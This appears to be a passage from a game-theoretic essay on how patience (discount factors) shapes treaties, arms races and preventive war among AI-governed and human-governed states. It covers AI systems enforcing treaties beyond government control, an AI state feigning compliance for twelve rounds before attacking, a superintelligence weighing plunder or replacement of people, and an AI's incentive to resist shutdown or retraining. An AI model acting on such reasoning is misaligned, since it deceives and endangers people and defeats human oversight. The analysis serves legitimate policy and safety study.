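Greater patience increases cooperation, even if only one state has it. An impatient state raises its own level of cooperation from 60 to 80 per cent when its partner is an AI-governed state instead of another severely impatient one, because it has more to lose. But for the same average discount factor, a pair cooperates less when the gap between its members is wider. The second and third pairs in the table both average 0.675, and the first and last both average 0.4, but in each case the pair with equal discount factors cooperates more. A state that already complies fully can't use its extra patience to comply more, so it can't make up for its partner's impatience.

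The more patient state contributes more but receives a lower payoff. In the second pair, the impatient state gets 3.4 per round, exactly the minimum it needs, while the AI-governed state gets 2.4. If the AI-governed state instead paid the impatient state 0.4 per round to comply fully, it would get 2.6. Tolerating partial compliance meets the same demand but leaves the AI-governed state 0.2 per round worse off, though it may be easier to defend in public than a payment.

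The effect of group size depends on who is in the group. If all members are equally patient, size makes no difference in this model. If a pact between one state at 0.95 and one at 0.4 doubles to two of each, the impatient states' level falls from 80 to about 77 per cent, because each now faces another impatient state as well as the patient ones. Each patient state also now faces another patient one, which could outweigh this effect if the patient states had room to cooperate more. Haag and Lagunoff proved that larger groups cooperate more, on average, if the members that comply only partly are patient enough.

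These are the best levels a group could reach with unchanging behaviour, and real groups may do much worse. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann let people choose intermediate levels, cooperation fell sharply. The option of partial compliance seemed to escalate conflict instead of helping people build trust gradually.

### Giving impatient members a larger share

If the total of the minimum shares is below 1, the patient states can keep the impatient ones in the pact by giving them more. The difficulty is deciding which patient state should provide it. Suppose two AI-governed states each gain 2 per round from a missile cap, and a severely impatient neighbour will keep to the cap if it receives 0.4 per round. Either AI-governed state would rather give the full 0.4 than lose the cap, but each would prefer that the other give it.

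A second full payment would add nothing, so this resembles a best-shot good, the kind with the most free riding. Patience makes the free riding worse because, as in Fearon's model of bargaining, states that lose little by waiting can hold out for a long time.

The members could write each state's contribution into the pact and treat a missed payment as a breach. Patient states should be easy to deter, since each needs only 5 per cent of the gains to stay in. But if ten states shared the payment, each would owe only 0.04 per round. The other nine would rather cover one missing contribution than give up the cap, so no one would believe their threat to end it. A smaller penalty on only the state that failed to pay would work better.

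### Leaving impatient members out

The patient states could instead make a pact among themselves. This would not work for the sea wall, because the water would still come through an outsider's coast. It also fails in the price-fixing model, where an excluded firm could undercut the cartel and take the whole market.

Exclusion can work in the fishing example, but the outsiders don't limit their fishing and still benefit from the members' restraint. If eight states restrain themselves and two stay out, each member gains 1.4 per round and each outsider gains 2.4. Other states may then want to be excluded too.

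The smaller pact is also more fragile. Suppose three of the ten states have a discount factor of 0.2, two have 0.4, three have 0.7 and two have 0.95. Without the three least patient states, the remaining seven can keep the pact, because their lowest discount factor, 0.4, is just above the threshold of 0.39. If one of the states at 0.7 then has a revolution and leaves, the threshold rises to 0.47 and the two states at 0.4 drop out. With only four members left, the threshold rises again, to 0.78, so the other two states at 0.7 leave. That leaves the two AI-governed states, which can't gain from restraint by themselves.

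The members can reduce these problems if they have something else to withhold, such as access to their ports or markets. A state that cares only about the present may then join to avoid the immediate loss from being excluded.

### Designing a pact to survive breaches

The members could also agree that the pact will continue after a few breaches. This protects it from accidents and from one unreliable government, but it weakens deterrence. If the ten fishing states promised to ignore up to two breaches, the first state to break the limit would get 2.7 per round instead of 2 and lose nothing later. Every member, including the most patient, would therefore want to be one of the two.

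The pact has to punish a state that cheats without ending restraint among the others. To do this, the members must know who cheated and have a penalty that falls mainly on that state. They could also name in advance the states that would never comply and exempt only those, so that no other state could claim an exemption.

Another method is to limit how much any single breach can achieve. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how the United States and China might agree to share future resources before either knows which of them will pull ahead through AI. They could grow in proportion to each other and respond to any small breach with a small retaliation. This would work only if each side could observe the other's capabilities, no single breach could be decisive, and both sides were patient enough to care about later cooperation.

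Forethought compares this to the treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. That treaty made a first strike less attractive by keeping both superpowers vulnerable. Forethought warns that the balance could be fragile, because one side might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away. A severely impatient state would still fail the third requirement unless the gains from each breach were small.

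### Handing compliance to a longer-lived body

If a government is impatient because it expects to lose office, it could let a body that will outlast it decide whether the state complies. Many governments have let central banks set interest rates for a similar reason. If the new body had a discount factor of 0.95, the state's minimum share would fall from 60 per cent to 5. If two such states did this, they could keep a pact with one AI-governed state, because the three minimum shares would total 15 per cent instead of 125.

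The body might be an AI system bound to the treaty. Forethought suggests that each side could authorize such a system to retaliate against breaches, even when retaliation no longer served that side's interests. A state could also install a system that would damage the state if it broke the agreement. Or the members could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter any of them from cheating. A human force that powerful would tempt people to seize control of it. Forethought argues that an AI-controlled force could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, though no one has yet built or tested one.

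Verification may be the hardest part. A state could claim that its system would punish any breach, but its neighbours would need to know what the system would do. They would also need to know that the government could not secretly switch the system off or retrain it. If the government could do either, the outcome would still depend on its impatience.

The main objection to delegation is that voters lose control. A government that signs away decisions about weapons for fifty years also binds people who never chose it and may know much more than it did. Forethought acknowledges that states might make such agreements before they are wise enough, and suggests time limits and clauses that let an agreed-upon future AI model cancel a badly judged deal. Both safeguards weaken the commitment. As a fixed term nears its end, for example, members may race to improve their position for the next negotiation.

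In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that societies should keep democratic government even in a far future with very capable AI, partly because it can correct policy mistakes. An AI system that enforced a treaty regardless of what voters later learned would remove that advantage. They also argue that democratic institutions can make commitments, which suggests that a state may not have to give up control to become more reliable.

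Delegating very little may be enough for the missile cap. The AI system could control the missiles but obey any order to leave the pact after one round's public notice. The neighbours would see the notice and could respond as soon as the cap ended, so a government that withdrew would lose the benefits of restraint without gaining from a surprise breach. Even a severely impatient government would prefer to stay, and voters could still leave the pact if they changed their minds. The notice period only has to be as long as the neighbours need to respond, but the government must be unable to override the system sooner.

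## When does patience make a state more dangerous?

Patience discourages a state from breaching the missile cap, because a breach brings a brief gain and a lasting loss. But a patient state has more reason than an impatient one to attack if the losses would be heavy but brief and the attack might remove a rival permanently. A defeated neighbour also can't punish the attacker afterwards.

### An attack that pays off later

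Suppose that either state could try to conquer the other. An attack costs the attacker C at once and succeeds with probability p. The victor gets W in every round from then on. A failed attack leaves both states in ruins, with a payoff of 0 from then on. The pact is worth R per round to each state, so an attack is better for a state with discount factor δ when

pW/(1 − δ) − C > R/(1 − δ), or pW − R > C(1 − δ).

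The left side of the second form is the attacker's average gain per round. The right side is the cost of the attack, spread over all rounds.

As before, R is 3. Let W be 8, the two states' combined 6 under the cap plus the 2 that the victor saves on defence. If C is 3 and p is 0.4, pW − R is 0.2.

| | δ | C(1 − δ), to compare with 0.2 | Value of keeping the pact | Value of attacking | Chance of winning above which it attacks |
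|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-governed state | 0.95 | 0.15 | 60 | 61 | 39% |
| Human-governed state, mild case | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 | 7.7 | 49% |
| Human-governed state, severe case | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5 | 2.3 | 60% |

The AI-governed state attacks, although it has a 60 per cent chance of ruin, while neither human-governed state does. Here the patient state is the weak link. (The calculation assumes that a state cares only about its average result. One that dreaded ruin would want better odds.)

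If pW is no greater than R, a state won't attack however patient it is, because the left side of the condition is zero or less and the right side is positive. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of winning is 37.5 per cent or lower.

Making war more destructive does little to deter a very patient attacker. The attacker's loss from war would have to rise from 3 to 4 to deter a state with a discount factor of 0.95, and to 20 to deter one with a discount factor of 0.99. Better terms would require a smaller change, since an extra 0.05 per round would keep the AI-governed state in the pact, and an extra 0.2 would keep any state in it, however patient.

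The danger also affects the neighbour's behaviour. A mildly impatient state that expected an attack in the next round would strike first, because attacking is worth 7.7 to it and one last round of restraint is worth only 3.

### Why patient rivals may arm more

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model conflict over time in which the parties waste more when they value the future more. They also waste more when their resources are larger or can grow faster, and when fighting is more effective.

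The waste comes from arming. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) explains that parties without a common ruler have to divide their resources between producing things and building the means to take or defend them. In a single round, they would still rather split the output in proportion to their chances of winning than fight over it, because war destroys some of it.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, showed how this can change over many rounds. In their model, two sides compete for a prize in each round, and each has to pay for arms even if they settle. A war destroys part of the prize once and eliminates the loser. The winner then gets the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms. If D is the amount that war destroys and A is what the two sides together spend on arms per round, they fight when

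δ > D/(D + A).

For example, if war destroys 30 and peace requires spending 60 per round on arms, the threshold discount factor is one third. Even the severely impatient state, with a discount factor of 0.4, is above it.

The model assumes that the two sides cannot make a lasting agreement to limit their arms. A missile cap that inspectors could verify would reduce arms spending in peacetime and so raise the discount factor above which the two sides fight. If the cap cut their arms spending from 60 to 3 per round, that threshold would be about 0.91, and the AI-governed state's discount factor would still exceed it.

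When two states can choose how much to spend on arms, patience makes them spend more. If a war destroys half of one round's prize, two rivals with discount factors of 0.95 each spend almost seven times as much as two rivals with 0.7. In a similar calculation for a patient state fighting an impatient one, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, the state at 0.95 outspends the state at 0.7 by almost seven to one and wins 87 per cent of the time.

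An earlier version of the paper (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) comes closer to addressing unequal patience by adding a long-lived owner who faces a new challenger in every round. Each challenger cares only about that round and can sue the owner for a payment. The owner can buy the challenger off or go to court, which costs more at first but discourages later challengers if the owner wins. A more patient owner goes to court in a wider range of cases. An AI-governed state that faced demands from one short-lived government after another might likewise refuse a cheap settlement with one of them to deter later demands.

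### Do people fight more when the future matters more?

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students in Los Angeles. They paired the students and, without mentioning war, asked each to choose "split" or "flip" once per game, before the first round. If both chose to split, each got 20 points per round, which was a 50-point share of a 100-point prize minus 30 points for arms. If either chose to flip, a computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

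| Chance of another round | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from conflict | Choices in favour of conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A higher chance of another round made people much less cooperative in this experiment. Dal Bó had found the opposite in the prisoner's dilemma, using the same three chances. The main change came between having no second round and having a 0.5 chance of one. Conflict was clearly more common at 0.75 than at 0.5 in only one of the three sessions.

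The students followed the incentives only loosely. Just over half (39 of 72) chose conflict more often at both of the higher chances of another round than at zero, while five never chose it and three always did. Many were probably avoiding risk, since choosing conflict carried an even chance of losing points. The experiment also gave both players the same chance of another round, so it shows the effect of a longer future but not of a difference in patience.

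Repeated contact can still reduce fighting. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014), players divided their effort between producing and seizing resources. Those who met repeatedly put considerably less effort into seizing, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a violent start. To reach peace, players had to make themselves vulnerable and leave defeated opponents' resources alone. In the flipping game, a single defeat eliminated the loser for good, so the two sides had no later chance to make peace.

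### When one side is growing stronger

So far the chance of winning has stayed the same from round to round. If it shifts, the declining state may want to fight before it becomes weaker, which political scientists call preventive war. To avoid war, the rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but without a common ruler nobody can enforce the promise.

Fearon set out a model of this problem in 1995. A rising state and a declining one divide a resource worth 1 in each round, and the rising state proposes the division. If the declining state refuses, they fight. Each side pays a cost c once, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. The rising state wins with probability p₁ in the first round and with a higher probability, p₂, in any later one. The declining state refuses every offer in the first round, even the entire resource, if

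δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If the two states differ in patience, the relevant δ is the declining state's discount factor. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases from 30 to 70 per cent and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. The declining state then fights if δ is above one half.

A severely impatient state (δ = 0.4) would therefore accept its decline peacefully if the rising state offered it 85 per cent of the resource in the first round and 18 per cent in every later one. A mildly impatient state (δ = 0.7) would want 157 per cent in the first round, which is more than the whole resource, so it would attack. McBride and Skaperdas note that this kind of war depends on a limit on payments. If the rising state could add the missing 57 per cent from elsewhere, both sides would prefer peace, as long as the declining state received the money only after its chance to attack had passed.

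Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model with the same numbers. Of 72 students, half played with a 70 per cent chance of another round and half with a 30 per cent chance. Each student played a series of anonymous opponents, then repeated the series. In the second series, players refused 63 per cent of first-round offers when another round was likely and 51 per cent when it was unlikely, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The difference was much clearer for generous offers, those of at least 70 per cent of the resource, which players refused 61 per cent of the time when another round was likely and 35 per cent when it was unlikely.

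In theory, players should have refused every offer when the future was long and none when it was short. Much of the fighting in the short games probably came from low offers. The rising players should have offered 73 per cent but offered 63 per cent on average, and their opponents rejected nearly all offers below half. As in the flipping experiment, both players had the same chance of another round.

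If the AI-governed state is the one growing stronger, its patience creates a different danger. Suppose its chance of conquering its neighbour is 20 per cent now and rises by 5 percentage points per round until it reaches 80 per cent. With the payoffs from the earlier example, its best plan is to keep to the pact for twelve rounds and then attack. A less patient state, with a discount factor of 0.7, would attack after nine rounds, when its chance of conquest was 65 per cent. Because the AI-governed state would keep to the pact in every round before it attacked, the neighbour could learn very little about its intentions from its record.

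An impatient neighbour might do nothing even if it foresaw all this. The table shows how much the neighbour would lose from an attack after twelve rounds of peace, assuming that it gets nothing afterwards.

| Neighbour's δ | Value of the pact if it lasts for ever | Part of that value lost to an attack after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 5 | less than 0.0001 |

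A neighbour with a discount factor of 0.95 would attack first if it had a 40 per cent chance of winning, because the doomed pact is worth only 28 to it and an attack is worth 61. A mildly impatient neighbour with the same odds would wait, and by the time the danger was close enough to worry it, its chance of winning might have fallen to 20 per cent. An attack would then be worth 2.3 to it, less than one last round of restraint.

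A difference in patience can therefore prevent an early war and make a later one more likely. A preventive war would be more likely between two AI-governed states than between an AI-governed state and a human-governed one. Tingley quotes the political scientists Ripsman and Levy, who made a similar point about Britain and France before the Second World War. They wrote that democratic leaders usually have short time horizons, which reduces their incentive to use force now against a future threat.

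Early war is not always the wiser course. Tingley also quotes Bismarck, who said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". A pact that limits how fast either side can grow would be safer. Tingley cites work by Chadefaux showing that the commitment problem can disappear if the two sides can bargain over the distribution of power itself. But an impatient government would have to insist on such limits while it was still strong, and it would see little immediate benefit in doing so.

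### Would a patient victor plunder?

Thompson is much more hopeful about patience. Thompson models a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. Thompson removes people's protections from the model one at a time and asks how the superintelligence would then treat people.

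In the first case, people can still punish the superintelligence. If they would lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it, the superintelligence expects punishment and buys the zinc; otherwise, it steals the zinc.

In the second case, the state is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The state then has a reason to take less, so that people keep producing in its territory.

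In the third case, people have nowhere to go. Let S be what the superintelligence gets in the round when it takes everything, and s what it gets in each later round, once people have little reason or ability to produce. Let T be what it gets in every round from a tax that leaves people enough to keep working. (This T is not the temptation payoff from the missile example.) Taxing is at least as good as plunder when

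T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The same condition applies to the second case, where T is an amount small enough that people stay and s is what is left to take after they flee. If plunder yields 10 once and 1 per round afterwards, and a tax yields 4 per round, the threshold discount factor is 6/9, or about 0.67. A superintelligence with a discount factor of 0.95 would tax, because taxing is worth 80 to it and plunder is worth 29. One with a discount factor of 0.4 would plunder.

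Thompson suggests that a patient ruler might even limit its own powers, for example with a fixed tax schedule, so that people would invest more and there would be more to tax. By the same reasoning, a patient slave owner would avoid pointless cruelty. The owner would give enslaved people food, health care and education if this raised their output over the long run, but patience would not lead the owner to free them.

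In the fourth case, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the superintelligence wants more, it has to pay them in advance. It does so when

β ≥ I/E,

where E is the value of the goods it would get by trading, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is its discount factor between payment and delivery. If E is 5 and I is 4, a superintelligence with β = 0.95 would pay in advance and one with β = 0.7 would not. Thompson based this case on Leeson's work on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule.

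In the model, the superintelligence can't take back the advance once people have delivered. This is reasonable if people have already used up what they received, such as food or medical treatment, but not if they received money or machines and still have them. The model also assumes that the superintelligence can't force people to work.

According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only when the superintelligence is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. This conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions about what people produce.

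The first is that human output stays valuable. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might be able to make zinc more efficiently than people can, but doing so would take computing power away from more valuable work, such as designing spacecraft. It could therefore do better by leaving the zinc to people.

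But people also use land, energy and materials. Suppose that the superintelligence could pay C once to replace them with machines that brought it M per round from the same resources. It would do this when

M − T > C(1 − δ).

This is the same condition as for a lasting-advantage attack, with the machines' output in place of pW and the tax in place of the pact. Patience can therefore make replacing people more attractive, even though it protects them from plunder. For example, a superintelligence with a discount factor of 0.95 would replace people if the tax yields 4, the machines would yield 4.2 and the replacement costs 3. With a discount factor of 0.7, it would keep taxing them.

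Thompson also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might pay it to stop, and they would have more reason to pay if the harm were greater. But it is hard to see what they could offer a truly self-sufficient superintelligence.

The second assumption is that plunder lowers later income. In the table, the 10 from plunder and the 4 from taxes stay the same, but the amount the superintelligence can take after plundering varies.

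| Income per round after plunder (s) | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | none |

If a superintelligence could force people to keep working, or run their mines without them, plunder would hardly reduce its later income. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would then choose plunder once s rose above about 3.7.

Even if both assumptions hold, they concern people who are already in the superintelligence's power. Between two independent states, they can make conquest more tempting, because a patient victor that governs well enough to collect taxes for centuries gains more from winning. This increases W in the attack condition. In the earlier example, the AI-governed state attacked because victory was worth 8 per round. If the conquered people could lower that to 7.5 by credibly threatening to produce less, pW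 would be 3 and no state would attack, however patient. The threat to stop producing that Thompson describes could therefore help deter a war, as well as being useful after one.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade can remove the motives of humans and AI systems to attack each other. They begin with an AI system whose goals humans don't share. Humans would prefer to switch it off or retrain it, and it has a strong incentive to stop them, so each side expects aggression from the other. In their model this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by trying to disempower or destroy the other permanently, although the conflict would be very damaging.

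Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off would not solve this, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They propose giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then make many small exchanges, in which humans might, for example, provide computing power and receive a cancer treatment. Each exchange would leave both sides slightly better off, and the expected gains from all later exchanges could far exceed what either side would gain by attacking.

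In the lasting-advantage example, gains from trade add to R, the value of peace. If trade gave the AI-governed state an extra 0.2 per round, that state would not attack with a 40 per cent chance of winning, whatever its discount factor. Patience also makes trade more valuable. Gains of 0.2 in every round are worth 4 today to a state with a discount factor of 0.95, but only 0.33 to one with a discount factor of 0.4.

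Salib and Goldstein rely on courts to enforce the small contracts, but two states would have to enforce theirs by refusing to trade with a partner that cheated. These contracts should be easier to enforce than a promise of peace, because a state that loses one shipment survives and can withhold the next.

Like Thompson's argument, theirs depends on people having something that AI systems want. They argue that this will remain true for longer than many expect, partly because people may stay better than AI systems at some valuable tasks.

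The gains from trade would also have to grow with any shift in power. If the AI-governed state's chance of winning rose from 40 to 80 per cent, an attack would bring it 6.4 per round on average. Trade would then have to add at least 3.25 per round to the 3 it already gets from the pact, more than doubling what peace is worth to it.
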